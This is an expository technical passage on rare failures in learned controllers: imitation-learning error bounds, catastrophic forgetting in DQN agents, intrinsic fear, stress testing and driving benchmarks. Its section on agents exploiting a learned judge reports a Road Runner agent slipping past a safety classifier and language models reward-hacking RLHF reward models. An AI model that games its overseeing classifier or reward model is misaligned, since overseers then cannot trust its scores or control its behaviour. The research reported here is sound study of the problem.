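
### Safer policies produce fewer examples

Liu and Feng note that safety-critical events become rarer as a driving policy gets safer, which makes each further improvement harder. Suppose developers need 100 failures to find and correct a policy's next weakness. If the policy fails once per 10,000 miles, they need a million miles of driving. Once it is ten times safer, they need 10 million, and after another tenfold improvement, 100 million. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, according to the 2022 version of Liu and Feng's paper, so collecting 100 examples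 at that rate would take 10 billion miles.

The argument applies most directly to events that the policy itself causes. Children run into the road about as often no matter how well a car drives, and a car that brakes in time still records a useful example. Developers who learn from difficult encounters as well as failures therefore run short of examples more slowly, unless the car becomes safer by avoiding places where such encounters happen.

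### How one mistake leads to others

A cloned policy also has the problem that Pomerleau noticed with ALVINN: once it strays from the expert's path, further errors can follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound on the damage. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

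$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the policy never gets back on track and pays the full cost for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\ \approx\ \tfrac12\,\varepsilon T^2$$

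when mistakes are rare. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, a run of 1,000 steps loses about 48 steps on average, and a run of 2,000 loses about 187. If each mistake affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ measures accuracy only in states the expert visited. The bound assumes the maximum cost in all other states, so it describes the worst case when there is no data off the expert's path. A policy that returns to that path by itself does much better than the bound.

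Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, fill the gap by collecting data where the learner goes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions.
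3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

With enough rounds, and under technical conditions on the loss and the learning method, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

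Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve on the states collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove the main part of the bound by starting with the expert in control of the whole run and giving the learned policy control of one more step at a time. Each of the $T$ handovers adds at most $u$ times the policy's error rate.

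The factor $u$ depends on the margin for error. On an open road, an expert can correct a bad steering command within a few steps, so $u$ is small and the bound grows roughly linearly with $T$. Beside a cliff, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the run, in which case $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can supply the missing examples, but it can't make a fall less damaging. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids the quadratic term, even if it can query the expert during training.

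Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear rule set the steering five times a second from a small image of the track, and each training round added about 1,000 examples, or one lap. Cloned policies, which were trained only on the expert's laps, kept falling however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports three to four failures per lap for the cloned policy and nearly zero for DAgger with the same number of expert examples. The cloned policy was not overfitting, since its error on expert data not used in training was close to its training error.

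This is good evidence that thin data caused the falls, because the track and the type of policy stayed the same and more data from the expert's path did not help. The test counted only falls, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better recovery near the edge and how much from approaching it less often.

The same problem arose in Super Mario Bros., though without a fall. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no training examples from right beside one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger and the other iterative methods tested eventually learned to free him.

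DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. Gao and colleagues describe variants that reduce this work, such as HG-DAgger, in which a human takes over only when the policy performs poorly. They add that the extra data help only if the corrections are accurate and cover the relevant failures. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same contrast between quadratic and linear growth to agents built on language models.

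### When cloning avoids the quadratic term

More recent theory shows that cloning does not always need DAgger's help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. With $n$ recorded runs, the cloned policy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

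$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task enters only through $R$ and the size of $\Pi$. If each step can earn up to 1 point and the policy uses the same network at every step, the bound grows linearly with length, as DAgger's does in the favourable case.

The argument compares whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert and the cloned policy start in the same state and face the same chance events, their runs are identical until they first choose different actions. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. The cloned policy can do worse than the expert only in runs where they disagree, and then by at most $R$.

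Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, giving the cloned network the same architecture as the expert's so that an exact copy was possible. The shortfall did not increase significantly with the length of the run. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the quadratic term can return. When the best candidate errs at a rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, the general bound for ordinary cloning includes a loss proportional to $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which is quadratic in $T$ when $R=T$. Bagnell considers the assumption of an exact match generally far too strict. Foster and colleagues also show that if the expert acts partly at random, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of their length, even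 for a learner that queries the expert.

Interaction still helps a lot on some tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the next step. DAgger needs only a few runs because it can learn the correction, while an offline learner has to master the first action. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that interaction also helps when the expert's answers are noisy, because learning from recordings alone then degrades exponentially as the task gets longer, whereas learning from feedback on the learner's own attempts degrades at most polynomially.

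Even in the best case, the guarantee can allow failures in rare hazards. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.85 per cent of $R$. A policy that fails completely in one run in a million loses only 0.0001 per cent of $R$ on average, far below the bound. Foster and colleagues' result limits how errors build up over a run, but it bounds only the average loss across runs.

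### Small errors in continuous actions

The result also relies on exact agreement between policy and expert. That is realistic for a choice between left and right, but a cloned policy will almost never reproduce a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come very close to the expert's actions on average without exactly matching any of them. In that case, bounds that count disagreements guarantee nothing.

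Their main theorem uses two systems, each with its own expert, that produce the same recordings because neither expert strays in one particular direction. A correction in that direction steadies one system and destabilizes the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. If it copies the expert with a smooth, deterministic policy, then in at least one of the two systems small errors grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per step until they reach a ceiling. At that rate, an error is about 130 times larger after 100 steps and about 17,000 times larger after 200. This happens even though both systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out if the controller does nothing. For some unstable systems the factor is 2 per step, and no method of learning from expert recordings alone avoids it.

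In simulations of the stable construction, the cloned policy's error in closed-loop runs rose during training while its error on expert data fell. Random commands produced less error than any learned policy. A developer who looked only at error on expert data would have thought the policy was improving.

These worst-case results prove that such tasks exist but don't show how common they are. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' test also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow in this way. One remedy is to make the expert's data more varied. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning has an error bound that grows only linearly with task length if the expert's states vary enough in every direction and the expert's own control is stable.

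*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) achieves a similar effect by adding random noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions during recording. The noise pushes the robot slightly off its path, and the expert's next actions show how to return, so the learner doesn't need to query the expert repeatedly, as in DAgger. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it uses a new measurement. In a stable system, disturbances can then die out without the policy's imperfect corrections amplifying them. Near a real drop, both remedies reduce the safety margin, because the noise moves the robot closer to the edge and chunking delays its response.

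### Rare states that a policy can still handle

A policy may still learn what to do in rare states from common ones. None of these results proves that it must perform badly in rare states, because the theorem about gradients concerns noise in one estimate and the bounds on compounding error describe the worst case. Liu and Feng list better generalization as a possible solution and observe that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours.

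A simple steering task shows how this can work. Suppose the right steering angle is proportional to the car's distance from the middle of the lane. The training data contain 10,000 independent examples, the car's distance from the middle has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the recorded angles have random errors of 1 degree. Fitting a straight line through the middle of the lane gives the steering per metre with a standard error of

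$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.1}=0.1\ \text{degrees per metre}.$$

The data contain practically no examples at 1 metre from the middle, which is ten standard deviations out, but the policy's typical error there is only 0.1 degrees. The policy has learned to handle this rare state from the ordinary examples, so the theorem's assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing does not apply.

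The policy in Super Tux Kart was also linear, yet it failed without examples from near the edge. It had 1,425 inputs, three colour values for each of 475 pixels. Nearly identical laps probably left many of the corresponding weights poorly determined. The simple steering policy needs only one number, which can be estimated even from small movements within the lane. But that policy would also fail if the correct steering rule changed farther out, for instance on a gravel shoulder where the tyres lose grip. More recordings from the middle of the lane would make the fitted line more precise, but no more accurate on the gravel.

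## Experiments with reward-maximizing agents in simple simulated worlds

A steering rule that works within the lane can fail on the gravel beside it, where the right action is different. Lipton and colleagues built a similar change in the right action into Adventure Seeker, a game set on a simulated hill that ends in a drop. The game is simple enough to solve by hand, so the difficulty of the task does not explain an agent's repeated failures.

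### Adventure Seeker

The player's position $s$ runs from 0 at the bottom of the hill, on the left, to 1 at the top, on the right, and each run starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. The only actions are left ($a=-1$) and right ($a=+1$), and each step moves the player to

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+0.01\,a_t+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.01^2).$$

The random part $\eta$ is typically about as large as the deliberate part. The reward at each step equals the position. A player that goes past either edge falls, which ends the run, so it earns no more reward.

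The correct policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. By a rough calculation, an agent that turned back at 0.9 would earn about nine tenths of the highest conceivable reward and would fall off the edge in fewer than one step in a million. An agent that always goes right falls after about 50 steps, with fewer than 40 points.

Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on the game. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the values $Q(s,a)$, which simple Q-learning keeps in a table. The agent quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling. But as training went on, it drifted to moving right from every position and began falling again.

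A network uses the same weights for every position, so training on one part of the hill can change its estimates elsewhere. While the agent stays safe, it records steps from lower down, where moving right does bring more reward. Once the old falls have left its replay buffer, the network can extend that trend to the edge. The agent then climbs too far, falls, and has to learn about the danger again. A table would not have this problem, because changing the value of one state leaves the others unchanged.

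Moving right is dangerous almost only in the top 4 or 5 per cent of the hill, so the network must remember a narrow region where a safe agent records few steps. One step right ends in a fall about 3 times in 100,000 from 0.95, about 2 times in 100 from 0.97, and half the time from 0.99. The agent goes over the edge because its estimate of the reward there is wrong. The boundary theorem does not explain these falls, since the game has no cost budget and the best policy turns back before the edge.

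Lipton and colleagues found the same relapse in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole can fall to either side, and the cart can run off either end of the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per step. The agent receives 1 point per step wherever the cart is, so reward does not rise toward the limit as it does on the hill. An agent can evidently forget a danger even when it is not rewarded for approaching it.

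### Intrinsic fear

To keep the agent from forgetting the danger, Lipton and colleagues added a second network called a fear model, an early kind of safety critic. It estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer, where $k_r$ is the fear radius, and the earlier states of that run into a safe buffer. Every training batch for the fear model contains equal numbers of states from the two buffers, however rare catastrophes have become. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is practical because catastrophes are few.

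The algorithm then subtracts the predicted danger from the Q-network's learning target:

$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, Lipton and colleagues used $k_r=5$ and $\lambda=40$, so certain danger carried a penalty of 40 points a step in a game with a maximum reward of 1.

Such a penalty could ruin a good policy, but they prove a limit on the damage. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step of policy $\pi$, with each reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that the best policy $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. The policy $\tilde\pi$ that is best under the penalized reward then satisfies

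$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

This holds because the original best policy loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ under the penalized reward, and $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well under that reward. Removing the penalty cannot lower $\tilde\pi$'s reward. With $\lambda=40$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\tilde\pi$ therefore falls short of the original best policy by at most 0.04 points per step. At $\varepsilon=0.025$ the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, so it is useless for tasks like the cliff walk.

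The bound also assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem covers a model trained on $N$ examples and adds a loss proportional to $1/N$. An appendix adds a term for changes in the policy's state distribution, because the examples come from an earlier version of the policy.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear permanently stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the method also far outperformed the plain DQN. Results on three Atari games were more mixed. The agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three, and in Asteroids it also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it lost lives about as often as the plain agent. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points, in which case the reward caused its deaths, not forgetting.

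Lipton and colleagues also tried giving the DQN more of the catastrophic states from its memory, without a fear model, but it did no better than the plain DQN. They suspect that the agent needs a representation of the danger zone around the hazard.

With a short fear radius in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, it often gave probabilities of 0.1 to 0.5, which apparently let the agent correct its course earlier. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20.

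Intrinsic fear therefore both preserves examples from near the hazard, which addresses the shortage of data, and penalizes the agent before it reaches the hazard, which widens the safety margin. The failed oversampling and the late warnings both suggest that the penalty accounted for much of the benefit. A cleaner test would have kept the near-hazard examples in the DQN's own training data without adding a penalty.

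### Forbidden moves in Pong

Lipton and colleagues inferred forgetting mainly from the pattern of catastrophes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested for forgetting more directly in Pong, the table-tennis video game. They barred the agent's paddle from the bottom strip of the screen. For about four hours a person watched the agent and blocked every move into the strip, and then a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over. The agent lost points for each blocked attempt.

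For comparison, a second agent had the same human protection at first but afterwards received only the penalty. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best total score that unrestricted agents achieved, so the agent could never gain by entering the strip. Even so, its rate of entry levelled off above zero.

Saunders and colleagues then counted how often the protected agent still attempted forbidden moves after it had mastered the game. The agent normally picks moves at random according to its policy's probabilities, so some attempts might have been due to chance. They therefore also tested it with the most probable move every time, and they ran both versions with learning switched off (a learning rate of zero). The table gives the attempts per episode.

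| How the agent picks its move | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice explains at most a small part of the attempts, since removing it while learning continued made them more frequent. Switching learning off made them less frequent, with or without random choice. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting the danger and had to repeat its mistakes to relearn it.

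Examples of danger also quickly became rare. While the human was watching, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. After 200,000 frames, once the agent had learned to avoid the strip, the share fell to about one in 100,000. At that rate, the human would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples of forbidden moves.

The test with learning switched off shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but it does not prove that the lack of examples made the learning go wrong. Each update can also disturb a network's choices in states unrelated to the latest data, and switching learning off stops that too. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to keep the agent learning while changing only how many old examples of danger it sees.

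### Forgetting in current algorithms

These experiments used algorithms that are now about a decade old, but recent work still finds relapses in Cart-Pole. In all five runs of *NFQ2.0* (2025), an updated version of an early neural Q-learning method, performance worsened noticeably after about 200 episodes. The most stable policy came from training offline on the full dataset, so the data contained the information needed for stable control, but the policies produced during continued training had lost it. Some apparent relapses were less serious, since several policies that did badly in one test did well when retested from other starting positions.

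In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure forgetting by how much a learner's predictions change after it trains on its own predicted outcomes, rather than by its scores. These outcomes contain nothing new, so a systematic change means that the learner has lost information. In a DQN trained on Cart-Pole, this measure rose and fell with the size of the network's learning error, although the task never changed. On a simple curve-fitting task, training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting. Losing some old information may therefore help a learner, which is a reason to protect examples of danger in particular instead of trying to preserve everything. The measure does not show whether the information the DQN lost was about the pole falling.

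A parking experiment makes the role of the data clearer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One algorithm, PPO, discards its data after each round of updates, and its success on the first layout collapsed soon after training moved to the second. Another, SAC, which learns from a replay buffer of the last million steps, kept its skill on the first layout until about step 1.25 million. By then, half of the steps from that layout had left the buffer, and the remaining half made up a quarter of the buffer's contents.

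When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four layouts throughout training, each algorithm did about as well as when it trained on one layout at a time, so the networks were large enough to hold all four skills. Although the cars forgot ways of parking rather than dangers, the experiment provides evidence that the Pong test lacks, because SAC never stopped learning and remembered each skill for roughly as long as it kept the data for that skill.

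Experiments with explicit safety limits are harder to interpret. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence. A coffee mug stood in the way each time, and safety was measured by how far it tilted. CPO, an algorithm meant to keep that tilt within a limit, suddenly tipped the mug far more when the task changed to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the safety rule had not changed. The first increase could reflect unfamiliar movements, but the second is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already practised that task.

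Safe EWC, Coursey and colleagues' own method, discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It avoided the sudden increases, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. An arm that seldom reaches its goal has fewer chances to tip a mug. A third method had the lowest safety cost but almost never completed a task, so a low safety cost here is weak evidence that a policy has retained what it learned about the danger.

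Designers still store dangerous experience separately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot on two buffers, one of safe steps and one of steps that led to failure. They give the same reason for separating them as Lipton and colleagues, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of the second buffer.

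The experiments tested how far ahead the critic should look, which is much the same choice as setting the fear radius. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best when the robot met stronger pushes than in training. Shorter horizons could miss failures that developed over several steps. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to intervene too often.

A separate buffer of dangerous examples helps only if it includes the relevant kinds of danger. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic trained on data from a cautious policy, which may never grasp the bag it is supposed to move. The critic then learns little about dragging the bag across the table, even though it must later judge such actions.

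Repeating old failures in training also has limits. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studied models that predict the outcome of a robot's actions and often rate failing actions too highly. Training such a model more often on the failures already in its data left its rate of over-optimism at 78.3 per cent. In a separate comparison, one model was trained on 140 new failures of a policy and another on 140 failures made by altering successful runs partway through. On average, the first rated successful actions only 0.014 higher than failing ones, and the second 0.124 higher. The test cases were also altered runs, which favoured the second model, and the two sets of failures differed in type and timing. The result still fits Lipton and colleagues' failed oversampling, in that the kind of failure mattered as well as the number.

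The error that sends the agent over the edge of the hill has a modern counterpart. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) examined policies that learned from recorded data and then got worse when SAC continued to train them, probably because SAC overestimated the value of states missing from the recordings. More cautious estimates could prevent the decline, but they often also stopped the policies from improving.

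An agent might also learn about a danger without experiencing it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a few example image sequences of a fatal situation and penalized it when its own experience began to resemble them. The agent learned to avoid the fatal states in a simulated pavement environment. Because the method relies on examples, someone must already know what the danger looks like.

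### Agents that exploit a learned judge

In another of Saunders and colleagues' games, Road Runner, the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The classifier was supposed to block such deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner, where the classifier failed to recognize the danger. The corner looked unlike the rest of the game, so a shortage of similar training examples is a plausible cause of the failure. But the training labels also contained mistakes, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20 after Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier.

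Language models show a similar drift. Developers train a reward model on people's ratings of sample answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that, as this training proceeds, a growing share of answers falls outside the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found, across 15 datasets and four language models, that answers which exploit the reward model's errors lie far from the language model's original answers in the reward model's internal representation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) picked the highest-scoring of many answers and found more exploitation when the reward model had less training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement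 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave more weight to existing examples that resembled the language model's current answers, and reached a higher final reward without new data. In these cases, as on the hill, optimization leads a policy to places where a learned estimate is based on little data. But the reward on the hill is correct and a fall corrects the agent's estimate, whereas a fixed reward model keeps rewarding the same mistake. An unusual answer also has no physical margin, so the comparison can't be used to test the rival explanation.

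### From toy worlds to real machines

Simple simulated worlds let researchers rule out explanations that remain possible for driving on a road. On the hill and in Cart-Pole, a safe policy exists and the agent can follow it, so a small margin cannot by itself explain why a DQN that has learned to avoid the hazard starts failing again.

Most of these agents, however, were still learning when they failed. A controller whose weights no longer change cannot forget anything more, as the Pong test with learning switched off illustrates, but it can still have gaps that were present when training stopped. Because the Pong agent's probability of making a forbidden move varied so widely after it had mastered the game, two versions with similar scores could differ greatly in safety, and developers could not tell from a high average score which one they had.

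The hazards are also far simpler than those on a road. The hill has two edges that never move, and 120 examples were enough to train a classifier for the forbidden strip in Pong. Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, has ledges in many different rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, which would take a person at least a year to supervise. Traffic adds other people, weather and hazards that change from one encounter to the next. An agent trained with intrinsic fear also has to experience catastrophes before it can learn from them. Falling up to 14 times on a simulated hill does no damage, but a car that learned this way would have to crash.

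## Stress tests that search for rare failures

Developers can learn where a car fails without waiting for it to crash, by searching driving logs for rare situations or building them in a simulator. Random sampling is of little use because dangerous situations are too rare.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how rare difficult scenes were when Waymo, a driverless taxi company, assembled a public dataset of them. Software searched 6,391,012 miles of driving for 11 kinds of scene, including cut-ins, construction zones and debris on the road, and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 searched. Many of these scenes are unusual but not dangerous, so moments just before a collision are probably much rarer.

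### Finding the failures of agents that look safe

A controller can look safe because nobody has tested it enough. If it fails on average once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe a simulated humanoid that learned to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore have needed about 330,000 episodes for the same 95 per cent chance, which is more than the training took.

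Uesato and colleagues sped up the search by learning from the agent's own past. Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often, and often in similar ways. The method has three steps:

1. During training, record each starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start.
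3. Draw many starts at random, run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

Finding a failure in the typical humanoid agent took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. On a simulated racetrack, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took about 5 instead of 1,000. The computing time for the humanoid search fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

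These figures also give a rough estimate of how many risky starting poses the humanoid's training included. If the search needs about 33 tries to find a failure, the agent falls about 3 per cent of the time from the poses the search selects. Poses that risky can make up at most about one start in 3,300, or the overall failure rate would be higher, so training included at most about 90 of them. The falls are consistent with thin data, but they could also occur because these poses leave the humanoid little margin before it tips over.

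A simpler search reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. It usually beat random testing, but one humanoid agent no longer fell from any of those poses, though it still fell from others. The agent had apparently learned to handle the particular poses it had failed on, but not all similar ones.

Finding one failure does not show how often failures happen. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky starts more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Let $p(x)$ be how often start $x$ normally occurs, $q(x)$ how often the test uses it, and $C$ equal 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ runs is

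$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i.$$

Suppose one start in 1,000 is risky, and the agent fails from risky starts 10 per cent of the time and never from any other. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the test uses risky starts half the time, an average of one run in 20 fails. Weighting each failure by $0.001/0.5=0.002$ to correct for the extra risky starts gives the true rate of one in 10,000. Seeing ten failures takes about 200 runs instead of 100,000.

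The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that includes every start from which the agent can fail, but some choices of $q$ give noisier estimates than others. If $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$, the variance depends on the sum of $p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$ over all starts. This sum is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. So if two starts are equally likely under $p$ and one fails four times as often, it should get twice as many tests.

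With this method, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen by targeted testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Versions of the Pong agents with similar average scores could also differ greatly in safety.

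The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its predecessors. If the predictor assigns a low risk to situations that cause a new kind of failure, the test seldom tries them and often underestimates the failure rate.

Newer work still relies on importance sampling. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies it to a four-legged Go2 robot that fails about once in 2,800 simulated runs. At that rate, 50 runs on a real robot would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including a failure. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) covers failures that require both an unusual input and an unusual course of events after it. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, the failure happens once in a million runs. The search uses a generative model of both and shifts its samples toward outcomes with a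 higher danger score.

### Traffic that learns to provoke crashes

Choosing a risky start is not enough on a road, because danger also depends on what other drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to create danger. The traffic can learn nothing about how to do this from most moments of driving, which is the problem that the curse of rarity theorem describes. Dense reinforcement learning removes these uncritical moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), training the networks that choose the manoeuvres only on safety-critical data lets a test vehicle meet more rare events in less time.

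The resulting tests needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving. The researchers also used the method on test tracks, where a real automated car reacted to simulated vehicles through augmented reality. Its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes a Driver Licensing Test and a Driving Intelligence Test. Both start with a model of ordinary traffic based on real data and shift it toward safety-critical events.

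These methods train the test traffic on the denser data and leave the car under test unchanged. They can therefore show how often the car crashes and in what circumstances, but not whether its training data caused the crashes.

### Fail2Drive's matched pairs

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how a controller's driving is affected by changing one thing about a scene at a time. The benchmark contains 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator, with an average length of about 219 metres. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road. The other has the same location and traffic but adds or changes something, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian or a completely blocked road. Controllers are not allowed to train on any of the 17 kinds of change.

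Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned controllers three times each. They also tested a rule-based expert that receives exact information from the simulator. The table gives the percentage of routes completed successfully.

| Controller | Main input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
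| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact simulator data | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The seven learned controllers' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 did best on the standard routes but had the largest drop. It receives the positions of objects directly from the simulator, so poor vision does not explain its failures.

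The expert's small drop shows that the changed routes are solvable. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenes, so the routes may still be hard for a controller that has never encountered them.

The type of change made a large difference. The next table shows the average change in a combined score (the harmonic mean of success rate and CARLA's driving score) for the four strongest learned controllers.

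| Type of change | Examples | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects | Roadworks outside the car's lane, a crowd on the pavement | −4% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop | An animal instead of a pedestrian, a partly covered stop sign | −7% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks with parts missing | −34% |
| New behaviour needed | Waiting at a blocked road, following people on foot | −54% |

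In the blocked-road test, trucks, vans or hay bales closed the whole road, and the car had to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. Standard CARLA training includes only obstacles that a car can get past. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its score and TransFuser++ 26.7 per cent. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, the scores of all four controllers fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of the runs in which it was behind people walking in the lane.

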